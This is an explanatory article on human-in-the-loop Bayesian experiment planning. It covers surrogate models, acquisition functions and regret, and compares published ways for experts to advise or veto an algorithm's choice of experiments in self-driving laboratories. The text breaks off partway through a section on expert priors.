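# Human-in-the-loop Bayesian experiment planning and human oversight of experimental design

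## What does a Bayesian experiment planner do, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best settings for an experiment when each trial is slow or expensive. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict how untried experiments would turn out, and an algorithm called the planner uses those predictions to choose the next trial. Chemists use the method to raise the yield of a reaction, and biotechnologists use it to find good growing conditions for cells. The method is called Bayesian because the model starts with a probability distribution over possible results, the prior, and updates it after each measurement to produce the posterior. Harold Kushner described a search of this kind in 1964, and Jonas Mockus developed the theory in the 1970s. In 1998, Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch published an influential algorithm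 that combined the model and the rule for scoring candidate trials that most textbooks still teach first.

The method exists because researchers who rely on trial and error run out of money early. In *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) describe a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 variables, with each round taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars. They estimate that, at that price, researchers explore less than 0.1% of the feasible combinations.

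Classical design of experiments, the older approach, fixes the whole list of runs in advance. A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen levels, so eight variables at three levels each would need 6,561 runs. Fractional designs run only some of those combinations, and space-filling designs spread a smaller number of runs across the same space. In *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of all these designs, which is that a plan fixed beforehand cannot be adjusted to what the early runs reveal. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of all earlier runs to choose each new run or small batch. Stricker and colleagues cite an antibody-formulation project that found its best formulations in as few as 25 experiments.

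### The planning cycle

The basic cycle has six steps, and the whole series of experiments towards one goal makes up a campaign.

1. Researchers define the design space, which is the set of all experiments the planner may propose (for instance temperatures from 40 to 120 °C, any of three solvents, catalyst loadings from 1% to 5%). They also define the objective, the number they want to raise or lower.
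2. They run a few initial experiments. They may pick these at random, spread them evenly over the design space, or ask an expert for likely candidates. HEBO, an open-source planner, by default starts with one more random run than there are variables.
3. The planner fits a surrogate model to every result so far. The surrogate model predicts the result of an untried experiment and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction.
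4. The planner computes a score for the candidate experiments from the model's predictions. The formula for the score is the acquisition function.
5. A technician or a robot runs the candidate with the highest score.
6. The planner adds the new result to the data and goes back to step 3, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

At the end, the planner recommends a setting, usually the one with the best measured result. When measurements are noisy, that result may be partly due to luck, and the setting with the best *predicted* result can be the safer recommendation.

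### The surrogate model

Most planners use a Gaussian process as the surrogate model. Formally, a Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. In practice it supplies two numbers for every point of the design space: a mean, which is the prediction, and a standard deviation, which is the uncertainty. Two ingredients define it before any data arrive. The mean function $m(x)$ gives the result that researchers expect at setting $x$, and the kernel $k(x,x')$ states how closely the results at two settings should resemble each other. A common kernel, the squared exponential, depends only on the distance $d$ between the two settings:

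$$k(x,x')=s^2\,e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}.$$

Here $s$ is the typical size of the variation. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two settings must be before a result at one poorly predicts the result at the other.

Suppose now that the campaign has produced results $\mathbf{y}$ at a set of past settings. Write $\mathbf{m}$ for the results expected there beforehand, $K$ for the table of kernel values between every pair of past settings, $\mathbf{k}_x$ for the kernel values between those settings and a new candidate $x$, and $\sigma_n^2$ for the variance of the measurement noise. Then

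$$\mu(x)=m(x)+\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),$$

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x.$$

The predicted mean for a candidate is its prior expectation plus a weighted sum of the differences between past results and their prior expectations, with more weight on runs at similar settings. The predicted variance is the candidate's prior variance minus the part that past runs already explain.

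The formulas can be applied to a reaction whose yield depends only on temperature. Before any run, the chemists expect a yield of 50% at every temperature, give or take 10 percentage points, and they set the length-scale at 10 °C. One run at 80 °C gives 70%, with a measurement error of about 2 points. The model then predicts 69 ± 2% at 80 °C, 62 ± 8% at 90 °C and 50 ± 10% at 110 °C. The run moves predictions near 80 °C most of the way to the measured yield but has almost no effect on the prediction 30 °C away.

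The measured results $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. If the kernel's settings are held fixed, a reading from a mislabelled vial therefore reduces the model's uncertainty exactly as much as a sound reading would, while shifting the mean toward a wrong value. Planners usually re-estimate the kernel's settings as data arrive, so an odd reading can increase the uncertainty indirectly, but the equations don't identify it as an error.

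The textbook version also makes two assumptions that Yu and colleagues describe as often false in real laboratories. The first is that noise is equally large everywhere, although instruments tend to be noisier at the ends of their range. The second is that the function is equally smooth everywhere, although a material can change abruptly at a phase transition. Extended models relax both assumptions. Random forests, Bayesian neural networks and, more recently, large language models can replace the Gaussian process, but they give rougher uncertainty estimates or need more computation.

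### How the planner ranks candidates

The planner has to balance two aims. Exploitation means running experiments that the model already expects to do well, and exploration means running experiments whose outcome the model cannot yet predict. The upper confidence bound makes the balance explicit by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x)=\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x).$$

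A larger $\kappa$ favours exploration. For example, three reaction conditions might have predicted yields of 70 ± 2 (A), 66 ± 5 (B) and 60 ± 6 (C), where ± gives one standard deviation.

| Condition | Predicted yield | Score with κ = 1 | Score with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 ± 2 | **72** | 74 |
| B | 66 ± 5 | 71 | **76** |
| C | 60 ± 6 | 66 | 72 |

With the same data, the planner runs A when $\kappa=1$ and B when $\kappa=2$. It switches at $\kappa=4/3$, and would choose C only if $\kappa$ were above 6. Whoever sets $\kappa$ therefore helps choose the experiment before the planner proposes one.

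Expected improvement does without $\kappa$. It measures by how much a candidate would, on average, beat the best result so far, $f^{+}$, counting a shortfall as zero. For a normally distributed prediction it has the closed form

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\left(\mu(x)-f^{+}\right)\Phi(z)+\sigma(x)\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-f^{+}}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function and $\varphi$ the density of the standard normal distribution. If the best yield so far is 68%, the expected improvements are 2.2 points for A, 1.2 for B and 0.3 for C, and the planner runs A. If some other condition has already given 72%, they fall to 0.17, 0.28 and 0.05, and the planner runs B. A's narrow range leaves it little chance of beating 72 by much.

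A related score, the probability of improvement, measures only how likely a candidate is to beat the record, not by how much. With a record of 72%, that probability is 16% for A and 12% for B, so the planner would still choose A. Yu and colleagues warn that planners using this score tend to settle too early on what already looks good.

All these scores look only one step ahead. A planner could in principle work out how today's run would affect every later one, but the calculation becomes intractable even for two steps and would rely on an approximate model. Yu and colleagues think planning further ahead is worthwhile mainly when the budget allows very few runs.

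### Regret

Researchers compare planners by their regret, the gap between the results a campaign obtained and the best result possible. Over $T$ runs the cumulative regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f(x^{*})-f(x_t)\right),$$

where $x^{*}$ is the best setting in the design space and $x_t$ the setting of run $t$. If the best possible yield is 75% and three runs give 70, 66 and 74, the individual regrets are 5, 9 and 1, and the cumulative regret is 15. A chemist who wants one good recipe cares mostly about the last gap of 1 point. In a trial on patients the sum matters more, because somebody lives with the result of every run.

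For the planner that pairs a Gaussian process with the upper confidence bound there is a proof, due to Srinivas and co-workers, that with high probability

$$R_T\le\sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T},$$

with $C_1$ a constant that depends on the noise, $\beta_T$ the square of $\kappa$ at step $T$, and $\gamma_T$ the most information that any $T$ runs could provide about the unknown function. For common kernels the right-hand side grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per run shrinks towards zero.

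The guarantee requires that the true function be a draw from the same Gaussian process that the planner uses, with independent normal noise, and that $\kappa$ follow a schedule that rises during the campaign. For three candidate conditions and a 90% guarantee, the schedule that Yu and colleagues reproduce gives a $\kappa$ of about 2.8 in the first round and 4.1 in the tenth. Their example code fixes $\kappa$ at 2, and they remark that practitioners usually tune it by rule of thumb. A proof about regret is therefore a reason to trust the general design of a planner, but rather weak evidence about any particular campaign of thirty runs.

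Regret also counts only losses in whatever the objective measures, such as yield. A run that ruptures a vessel appears as a low yield, if it appears at all, so safety limits need a separate mechanism.

### Seeking the best result or the most information

Bayesian experimental design is a close relative of Bayesian optimisation with a different goal: it chooses the experiment that should teach the researchers most. Call the design of the experiment $\xi$, its outcome $y$, and the unknown quantity of interest $\theta$. The score, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) give it in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, is the expected information gain,

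$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}\left[\log p(y\mid\theta,\xi)-\log p(y\mid\xi)\right].$$

The bracket compares the probability of an outcome when $\theta$ is known with its probability when $\theta$ is unknown. If the two hardly differ, the outcome provides little information about $\theta$. The formula equals the mutual information between $\theta$ and $y$, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces it to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work.

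The two goals can lead to very different choices among the three reaction conditions. Suppose the chemists want to know all three yields, treat them as unrelated, and measure with an error of 2 points. For normal distributions, the expected information gain of one run is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\sigma_n^2)$, or 0.5 bits for A, 1.4 for B and 1.7 for C. C is the most informative run, but a planner seeking high yield would rank it last at either setting of $\kappa$.

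Rainforth and colleagues class Bayesian optimisation as a special case of Bayesian experimental design, because $\theta$ can be the location of the optimum. Yu and colleagues treat the two as related methods that differ in whether the researchers want an explanation or a decision. The classification matters little, but a person reviewing a proposed run needs to know which of these goals it serves, because a proposal that is sensible for one can look absurd for the other.

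Expected information gain is also hard to compute. The standard method nests one simulation inside another, and for most problems its mean squared error falls no faster than the amount of computation raised to the power −2/3. Halving the typical error therefore takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for ordinary simulation. Newer estimators have eased this problem, but they still depend on the model. Rainforth and colleagues concede that a rule of thumb may choose better experiments when nobody can build an accurate model.

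### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

Steps 3 to 6 of the planning cycle can run without anybody present. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and automated equipment runs them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) considers a laboratory self-driving once the results of one set of experiments determine the next, and considers a robot that works through a fixed list ordinary automation. King helped build Eve, a drug-screening robot described in 2015, and credits it with establishing the self-driving design.

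A recent example is the platform in *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, which maps the conditions under which molecules in solution separate into droplets. People define the initial search space. The platform then mixes the samples, images them and selects the next mixtures without further human input.

Against that background, researchers say "human in the loop" and mean quite different things.

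In work on wearable devices, the human in the loop is the person being measured. Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*, studied how to tune walking-assistance devices using physiological measurements of the wearer. Metabolic cost, the usual metric, is noisy and slow to measure, so a method that needs few trials is appealing. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, tuned three settings of a leg exoskeleton for both energy use, measured by breathing analysis, and comfort, which the wearer rated on a tablet. They ran as many trials as the wearer could do without tiring.

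Interface designers use "human in the loop" in the same way. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) describes problems in which the objective can be measured only through user evaluations that take considerable time or effort. The surrogate model and acquisition function are the same as those described above. The algorithm chooses the settings, and the wearer or user supplies the result $y$, which sometimes includes a judgement such as a comfort rating.

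An adviser is a person whose knowledge makes the search faster or cheaper, and Stricker and colleagues built their framework for this role. Their setting is a computer simulation of drug-producing mammalian cells in culture, with eight adjustable variables. The expert sees candidate recipes plotted by predicted product concentration and model uncertainty, sets a minimum for either, and picks from what remains. Such advice is information that a planner may weigh, discount or ignore.

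An overseer has authority to stop, change or reject an experiment or its data. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* recommends that responsible people approve every experimental plan and all executable code before an autonomous run. It recommends that they consider the hazards of the chemicals, containment and safe shutdown after a spill, the sequences of biological molecules, and the disposal of materials. It also recommends systems that prevent changes to the plan or code after approval. These recommendations are harder to follow when a language-model agent writes both the plan and the code.

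A chemist might advise the planner about condition B or overrule it. "That solvent usually degrades, so I would expect 60% rather than 66%" is advice. The planner can lower its prediction a little and still run B to see which prediction was closer. "That temperature is above the solvent's flash point and the vessel is open" is grounds for a veto, which binds the planner whatever B's score. Bad advice leads to extra runs, which regret will capture. A mistake in oversight may allow an accident or a false measurement, or block a harmless experiment that would have been the best of the campaign. Regret captures the accident poorly or not at all.

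One person often holds both roles, and the literature tends not to distinguish them. Stricker and colleagues say an expert is needed partly to judge safety and regulatory acceptability. Their dashboard displays predicted performance, model uncertainty, the probability of meeting product-quality limits, and robustness to small deviations in the recipe. These quantities help the expert advise, but to judge a hazard outside the modelled limits, the expert would have to rely on knowledge the dashboard does not provide.

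From here on, "human in the loop" means an adviser or an overseer, not the person the experiment measures. Both advisers and overseers can act at several points.

| | Adviser | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | Narrows the design space to promising settings; suggests initial experiments; supplies a prior | Removes hazardous settings from the design space; sets safety limits; approves the plan and the code |
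| During the campaign | Picks from a shortlist; proposes an alternative; changes the balance between exploration and exploitation | Refuses a proposed run; halts a run in progress; rejects a faulty measurement; ends the campaign |
| After the campaign | Interprets the fitted model; helps choose between the best measured and the best predicted setting | Demands repeat runs; decides whether anyone may use the recommended setting |

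The same on-screen action can belong to either column, and software that doesn't distinguish the two can undo an overseer's decision. Yu and colleagues describe a simple human-in-the-loop version of the planning cycle in which the planner shows a shortlist and the expert either selects a candidate or rejects them all and names another. The planner then records the experiment performed and its result, but not the rejection.

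Suppose the chemist refuses B at $\kappa=2$ and runs A instead. If the model treats the two conditions as unrelated, B's score is still 76 in the next round, and the planner proposes it again. This is tolerable, and perhaps even useful, if the planner only advises, because the chemist may have misjudged B. But if the chemist refused B because it is dangerous, B has to be removed from the design space so that the planner can't propose it again.

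## How can a person and an algorithm share the choice of the next experiment?

Researchers have published at least four ways for a person and an algorithm to share the choice. The planner can propose experiments for an expert to accept or override, or it can offer a deliberately varied short list. The expert and the planner can each choose an experiment in every round. The planner can also keep choosing experiments alone and incorporate the expert's opinions whenever they arrive. These arrangements differ in how long the laboratory waits for a person and in whether that person can stop an experiment.

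### The planner proposes and the expert may override

The chemist who refused condition B was using the simplest arrangement. Yu and colleagues insert it into the standard planning cycle at the point where the planner has scored the candidates:

1. The program checks whether this round needs a person. If it doesn't, the laboratory runs the top-scoring candidate as usual.
2. If it does, the planner shows the expert a handful of the highest-scoring candidates.
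3. The expert selects one, or rejects them all and names another experiment, and the laboratory runs it.

This approach is attractive because the expert doesn't have to turn intuition into mathematics. Much of what a chemist knows is tacit, and Yu and colleagues think writing it into a prior usually takes a strong background in statistics and machine learning.

Yu and colleagues suggest consulting the expert in every round, only when the model is very uncertain, or only when several candidates have nearly equal scores. The last two conditions select the rounds in which advice is most useful, but they don't check for hazards. If the planner confidently predicts a high yield from an open vessel heated above the solvent's flash point, neither condition is met and the experiment runs without anyone reviewing it.

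The sample code in the same tutorial gives the expert less power than the written algorithm does. In each of 30 rounds, it prints five candidates and prompts the user to type the number of one, repeating the prompt until the number is valid. The user cannot reject all five without shutting the program down.

A list of the top-scoring candidates can also leave the expert almost nothing to decide. Scores usually vary smoothly across the design space, so the five best candidates may be 80, 80.5, 81, 81.5 and 82 °C. Yu and colleagues note that the search used by HEBO, the planner in their example, tends to spread out its suggestions, but the algorithm as written doesn't require this.

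### The expert picks from a varied short list

Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, make variety an explicit goal. Their method starts with an optional step in which the expert names some of the initial experiments and the algorithm spreads the remaining ones around them. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The planner finds the candidate with the highest acquisition score, $x_{\mathrm{top}}$, as it would in ordinary Bayesian optimisation.
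2. It searches for a set of alternatives that score well and also differ from $x_{\mathrm{top}}$ and from one another.
3. The expert sees $x_{\mathrm{top}}$ and the alternatives, with the predicted result and uncertainty of each, and picks one.
4. The laboratory runs it, and the planner adds the result to its data.

The search in the second step has two objectives. If the expert is to see $p$ options, the planner needs $p-1$ alternatives $x_1,\dots,x_{p-1}$, and it tries to maximise both

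$$\hat U=\sum_{i=1}^{p-1}U(x_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat S=\det K,$$

where $U$ is the acquisition function and $K$ is the table of kernel values between every pair of options, including $x_{\mathrm{top}}$. The determinant is close to zero when any two options are nearly the same and grows as they move apart. For two temperatures, with the length-scale of 10 °C used earlier and $s=1$, it is 0.01 if they are 1 °C apart, 0.63 at 10 °C and 0.98 at 20 °C.

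Maximising $\hat U$ alone would make every alternative a copy of $x_{\mathrm{top}}$, while maximising only $\hat S$ would scatter the alternatives as widely as possible, however unpromising they were. The planner therefore computes the Pareto front, the set of lists that cannot gain on one objective without losing on the other. It then picks the list at the "knee" of the front, the point beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on the other.

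Without $x_{\mathrm{top}}$ on the list, a search for variety can miss a clearly best experiment by placing its options on either side of it. Including $x_{\mathrm{top}}$ also lets an expert with no opinion pick the top scorer and get ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

Savage and del Rio Chanona hypothesize that a discrete choice suits people better than a continuous one. In one of their test problems, an expert would have to set eight numbers to specify an experiment from scratch. Choosing among four options takes less effort, and the expert can do it remotely from pictures of each option. If the options were nearly identical, the expert would in effect have to estimate a gradient by eye, a task better left to the computer. Their experiments don't test the hypothesis directly, because none compares people picking from a list with people choosing settings freely in every round.

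On one screen from their tests, all four options had the same acquisition score, and three also had identical predicted means and standard deviations. The expert could therefore use domain knowledge to choose among those three without accepting a lower score.

#### Tests with simulated and real experts

Savage and del Rio Chanona first simulated the expert with simple rules. One expert always picked the option with the best true value, an adversarial one always picked the worst, and others picked the best with a set probability. A "trusting" expert always took $x_{\mathrm{top}}$, which reproduces standard Bayesian optimisation.

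On two-variable functions without measurement noise, the simulated expert had to pick the best option 75% of the time to beat the standard method. With noise equal to 5% of the function's range, picking at random from four options matched the standard method, and with 10% noise it did better. Longer lists of options helped simulated experts who chose well and made the adversarial one slightly worse.

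Savage and del Rio Chanona (2023) wrote in *Expert-guided Bayesian Optimisation for Human-in-the-loop Experimental Design of Known Systems* that the method recovers the regret of standard Bayesian optimisation even when the practitioner is uninformed. The later tests support this claim for noisy problems but not for the noise-free two-variable functions.

They also complicate the human results, because if random picking can beat the standard method, some of the benefit comes from the variety of the list and would appear no matter who chose.

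The human participants were chemical engineering postgraduates. Each could choose up to 8 starting points and then made a choice in each of 32 rounds. For comparison, Savage and del Rio Chanona ran standard Bayesian optimisation 32 times on each problem.

The first problem was to design a coiled tube reactor by adjusting five variables, including the radius of the coil and the frequency at which the flow pulses. A full simulation of one design takes about an hour, so the participants worked with a statistical approximation built from 75 such simulations. The six participants found better designs than the standard method did on average, and they stayed ahead throughout, though their lead shrank as the rounds went on. (Other researchers have responded to the same pattern by handing control to the algorithm midway.)

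The second problem was a simulated culture of cyanobacteria that makes a blue pigment. Participants set the light and the nitrogen feed for each quarter of a 200-hour run. They again beat the standard method on average, but much of the gain came from the starting points, which they chose before using the short list. Participants tended to begin with simple patterns, such as constant light or a steady ramp, and these worked better than random schedules.

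The experiments support letting informed people choose the first few runs. They are weaker evidence for the short list itself, because they had few participants and no comparison with a computer picking at random from the same lists.

#### No way to say no

The participants' comments showed that the design gave them no way to reject options. One wanted to be able to say that none of the options was any good, and another asked not to see a particular option again. As with condition B, an option that everybody avoids keeps its high score and keeps being recommended. One participant picked an option he expected to fail, just "to stop it getting recommended".

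Savage and del Rio Chanona deliberately left out a negative vote, because an expert's mistaken dislike could remove the best experiment from the search. Their method does let an expert name a different experiment when no option appeals, although they turned this off in their tests. Omitting the negative vote is defensible when the expert is an adviser. It would be a bad choice for an overseer, because the participant's way of getting rid of an unwanted option was to run it, and an overseer wants to prevent dangerous experiments from being run. Some later methods do collect accept and reject labels.

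### The expert leads and the algorithm explores

Gupta, Shilton and colleagues (2023), in *BO-Muse*, start from a different complaint, which is that experts stick too closely to what they know. They cite research in which people facing repeated choices strongly favoured options that had already paid off, and they expect specialists to be more prone to this than other people. Their algorithm leaves the expert in charge of half the experiments and uses the other half to look elsewhere:

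1. The algorithm picks one experiment by the upper confidence bound, with a large weight on uncertainty.
2. The expert picks one experiment by any method at all.
3. The laboratory runs both.
4. The expert and the algorithm both see both results, and the next round begins.

The large weight is meant to offset the expert's caution. Gupta and colleagues multiply the usual value of $\kappa^2$ by about 7, which makes $\kappa$ about 2.6 times as large. They derive a range of acceptable multipliers from their theory and say they chose a point within it "somewhat arbitrarily".

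#### What the proof claims

Gupta and colleagues measure regret per round, counting only the better of the two experiments. They prove that its average over the campaign shrinks towards zero, as it does for an ordinary planner. The result holds even if the expert chooses arbitrarily or tries to sabotage the search. In that case the algorithm is running an ordinary search with two experiments per round instead of one, and the extra data may be of little use. The proof assumes that the true function fits the algorithm's kernel, and it doesn't cover any damage a saboteur's experiments might do to the laboratory.

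Their stronger claim is that the pair converges faster than either the expert or the algorithm alone. This needs several assumptions about the expert, who must:

- behave as if applying an upper confidence bound to a mental model of the experiment, with at least a little exploration;
- improve that model as results arrive, so that its error falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds;
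- start with a better grasp of the problem's structure than the algorithm's general-purpose kernel provides.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem proves less than the claim suggests. Its limit on the pair's regret is a kind of average of two other limits, one for a planner using the expert's mental model and one for a planner using the algorithm's kernel, so it can't be lower than the lower of the two. The claim that the pair beats the expert alone therefore depends on the assumption that an expert working alone explores too little to achieve the first limit. That is plausible for many experts, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that when the expert's better limit dominates the average, the algorithm has to explore so heavily that the advantage may appear only in very long campaigns.

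#### Tests of BO-Muse

Gupta and colleagues tested BO-Muse on four standard test functions with a simulated expert who knew useful features of the function but explored little. BO-Muse did better than most of the alternatives with the same number of experiments. Pairing the simulated expert with an algorithm that only explored worked poorly.

Gupta and colleagues then recruited four postdoctoral researchers and four postgraduates to tune two settings on each of two machine-learning classifiers that predict whether a chemical is biodegradable. Four participants, chosen at random, worked with BO-Muse and the other four worked alone, all with 3 random starting points and 30 further iterations. The group using BO-Muse reached lower error on both classifiers than the people working alone. They also ran an algorithm with no human partner, but the advantage Gupta and colleagues report is over the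 unaided people. With four people in each group, one unusually good or bad participant could account for much of the difference.

In the more interesting case, a single expert on high-speed impacts designed a shield to protect a spacecraft from a steel cube travelling at 7 km/s. The expert found two workable designs in the first four rounds, then spent the next four trying without success to make them lighter. Throughout, the expert seemed to ignore the algorithm's experiments. After that, the expert began borrowing from those experiments and soon arrived at the best design of the campaign. It had a polymer outer layer against a metal backing and resembled no established flight hardware.

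Gupta and colleagues present this as a showcase, and with one expert and no comparison it couldn't serve as an evaluation. It still illustrates why they run the algorithm's choice every time. If the expert had picked from a short list, those eight unfamiliar designs might never have been tested, leaving nothing to borrow.

### The laboratory never waits

In all the arrangements so far, the laboratory stops at some point to wait for a person's answer, which programmers call blocking input. With non-blocking input, the experiments continue and the answer takes effect when it arrives. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) argue that blocking input defeats the purpose of a self-driving laboratory, and split the work into two processes that run in parallel.

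The first process runs the experiments:

1. The planner fits the surrogate model to the results so far.
2. It loads the latest model of the expert's preferences, however old that is.
3. It scores candidates using both models and runs the best one.

The second process runs at the expert's pace:

1. The program takes pairs of experiments from the campaign and asks which of the two the expert prefers.
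2. When an answer comes, it updates the preference model and saves it for the first process to use.

The preference model gives each experiment $x$ a hidden rating $r(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the expert prefers $x_0$ to $x_1$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x_0)}}{e^{r(x_0)}+e^{r(x_1)}}.$$

A rating one point higher means a 73% chance of being preferred, and three points higher means 95%. The planner then ranks candidates by

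$$\alpha(x)=\hat f(x)+\gamma\,\hat r(x),$$

where $\hat f$ is a random draw from the surrogate model, $\hat r$ is a random draw from the preference model, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the expert's opinion gets. Ranking by a random draw (a method called Thompson sampling) produces exploration automatically, because the draws vary most where the model is uncertain.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts only. In each round, the simulated expert had a 10% or 25% chance of giving three answers. On four mathematical test functions, it preferred whichever point lay closer to the true optimum. When the surrogate was a Gaussian process and the chance was 10%, fewer than 100 answers on average clearly improved the search on all four functions. With a neural network as the surrogate, the feedback made the search worse on one of them. Kristiadi and colleagues blame the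 fixed weight, $\gamma=1$, and suggest lowering it as real results accumulate.

This test is generous because no real expert knows how far each experiment is from the best one. A second test used an expert whose preferences pointed away from the optimum. Even at 10%, the answers shifted the search towards the expert's preferences, and the shift was larger at 25%. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as a way for an expert to impose a constraint that the objective leaves out, such as ease of synthesis. However, a mistaken expert would misdirect the search through the same mechanism, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases.

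They also used three drug-discovery datasets. In place of a human expert, they used a preference model that other researchers had trained on the judgements of 35 chemists. Occasional feedback again shifted the search towards the preferred molecules. Asking only the most informative questions, to save the expert's time, did worse than asking about random pairs.

### What waiting costs

*La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on self-driving laboratories run by AI agents, cites a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours deciding on 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. An AI agent needed about 1 hour of reasoning and achieved twice the throughput. These figures don't measure the quality of the decisions.

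Whether a 13-minute delay matters depends on how long an experiment takes. The delay is trivial if each run lasts a week, as in many materials problems, but it makes the campaign 65% longer if a robot finishes a run every 20 minutes. Nights and weekends can cause much longer delays than the thinking does. A proposal that is ready at 6 p.m. and waits until 9 a.m. leaves the robot idle for 15 hours, enough time for 45 runs.

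A short list reduces the time each decision takes, but the expert still has to respond in every round. BO-Muse also requires a response every round, and it takes more effort because the expert has to devise an experiment. The override arrangement can be less work for the expert than either if the program consults the expert only in some rounds.

### Which arrangement gives the person a veto?

| Arrangement | Does the laboratory wait? | Can the person stop a proposed experiment? |
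|---|---|---|
| Expert may override | In the rounds when the program asks | Yes, but only in those rounds |
| Varied short list | Every round | Yes, for that round, by picking or naming another experiment |
| BO-Muse | Every round | No; the algorithm's own choice always runs |
| Non-blocking feedback | Never | No; a dislike only lowers the score |

The override arrangement and the short list both let the expert reject everything the planner proposes and name another experiment. In both, the planner doesn't record the rejection, so it lasts for only one round. The tutorial's sample code and the tests of the short list left this option out. The person is an adviser in all four arrangements, so these are gaps only if a laboratory relies on one of them for oversight.

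Non-blocking feedback is the least suitable for that purpose. An expert's objection may arrive after the robot has started the run, and even if it arrives in time, a high enough predicted yield can still outweigh it. Raising $\gamma$ would make the objection's being outweighed less likely, but not impossible.

The override arrangement could provide a lasting veto with two changes. The program would have to pause for a person's approval whenever a proposed experiment might be hazardous, regardless of the model's uncertainty, and delete refused experiments from the design space. Pausing for approval brings back some of the waiting that self-driving laboratories are meant to remove. A laboratory can recover part of that time by excluding experiments known to be hazardous before the campaign starts, so the robot stops only for cases nobody has judged in advance.

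## How is an expert's belief put into the algorithm?

A planner ranks experiments by score, so a chemist's hunch can affect the ranking only after it is turned into numbers. Kristiadi and colleagues did this by adding a preference rating to each candidate's score. Other researchers multiply the score by a probability, alter the surrogate model, or start the search in regions that the expert names. The expert's input ranges from a probability distribution over the whole design space to a series of choices between two options. Questions that are easier for the expert generally require the algorithm to assume more in order to use the answers.

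### A probability for where the best setting lies

Prior knowledge can enter a Gaussian process through the mean function or the kernel, but neither suits what most experts know. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) observe in *πBO* that practitioners can often name the range in which the best setting probably lies. Their example is that many users of Adam, an algorithm for training machine-learning models, know that its best learning rate is usually near 0.001. A laboratory could use such knowledge by restricting the design space to the favoured range, but if that range excluded the best experiment, the algorithm could never find it.

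πBO keeps the whole design space and asks the expert for a probability distribution $\pi(x)$ over where the optimum lies. In round $n$, the planner multiplies the acquisition function by a power of that probability:

$$\alpha_n(x)=\alpha(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/n}.$$

The user sets $\beta$ to express confidence in the distribution. As $n$ grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the multiplier approaches 1, so in late rounds the planner ranks candidates almost entirely by the ordinary score.

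If a chemist gives condition A a probability of 0.8 and condition B a probability of 0.2, the belief favours A by a factor of $(0.8/0.2)^{\beta/n}=4^{\beta/n}$.

| Round | Weight of A against B, β = 10 | Weight of A against B, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 3 | about 100 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.15 to 1 | |

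When the best yield so far was 72%, the expected improvement was 0.17 points for A and 0.28 for B, so the planner would run B without the chemist's belief. With that belief and $\beta=10$, it would run A until about round 27 and then switch to B, provided the expected improvements didn't change.

In their tests, Hvarfner and colleagues set $\beta$ to a tenth of the planned number of rounds. The exponent is then 1 a tenth of the way through the campaign and 0.1 in the last round. In a campaign of 100 rounds, this setting gives the belief so much weight at the start that the chemist effectively chooses the first few experiments and the planner only fine-tunes them (see the table). The belief still can't rule out any experiment, because $\pi(x)$ has to be greater than zero everywhere.

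Most of the evidence comes from tuning machine-learning models. Hvarfner and colleagues compared πBO with a planner that ran the expert's favourite setting first and then ignored the belief. When the belief was accurate, πBO's regret was up to ten times lower, so the belief was useful for more than choosing where to start. The other planner's later runs were often little better than its first few. On an image-classification task, πBO did better after four rounds than an ordinary planner did after fifty.

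In these tests, however, the researchers built the beliefs from known optima or centred them on published default settings, rather than asking an expert for a distribution. The results show how much a good $\pi(x)$ helps, but not whether a chemist could write one for eight interacting variables. Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024), in *Looping in the Human*, expect writing one to be very difficult in practice.

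### Beliefs that reshape the surrogate model

Experts also know things that don't concern the location of the optimum. A chemist knows that no yield can exceed 100%, and may be sure that 80 °C beats 120 °C without knowing by how much. Hvarfner, Hutter and Nardi (2023), in *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization*, accommodate both kinds of belief by changing the surrogate model instead of the score. Their method, ColaBO, exploits the fact that a Gaussian process is a distribution over whole functions:

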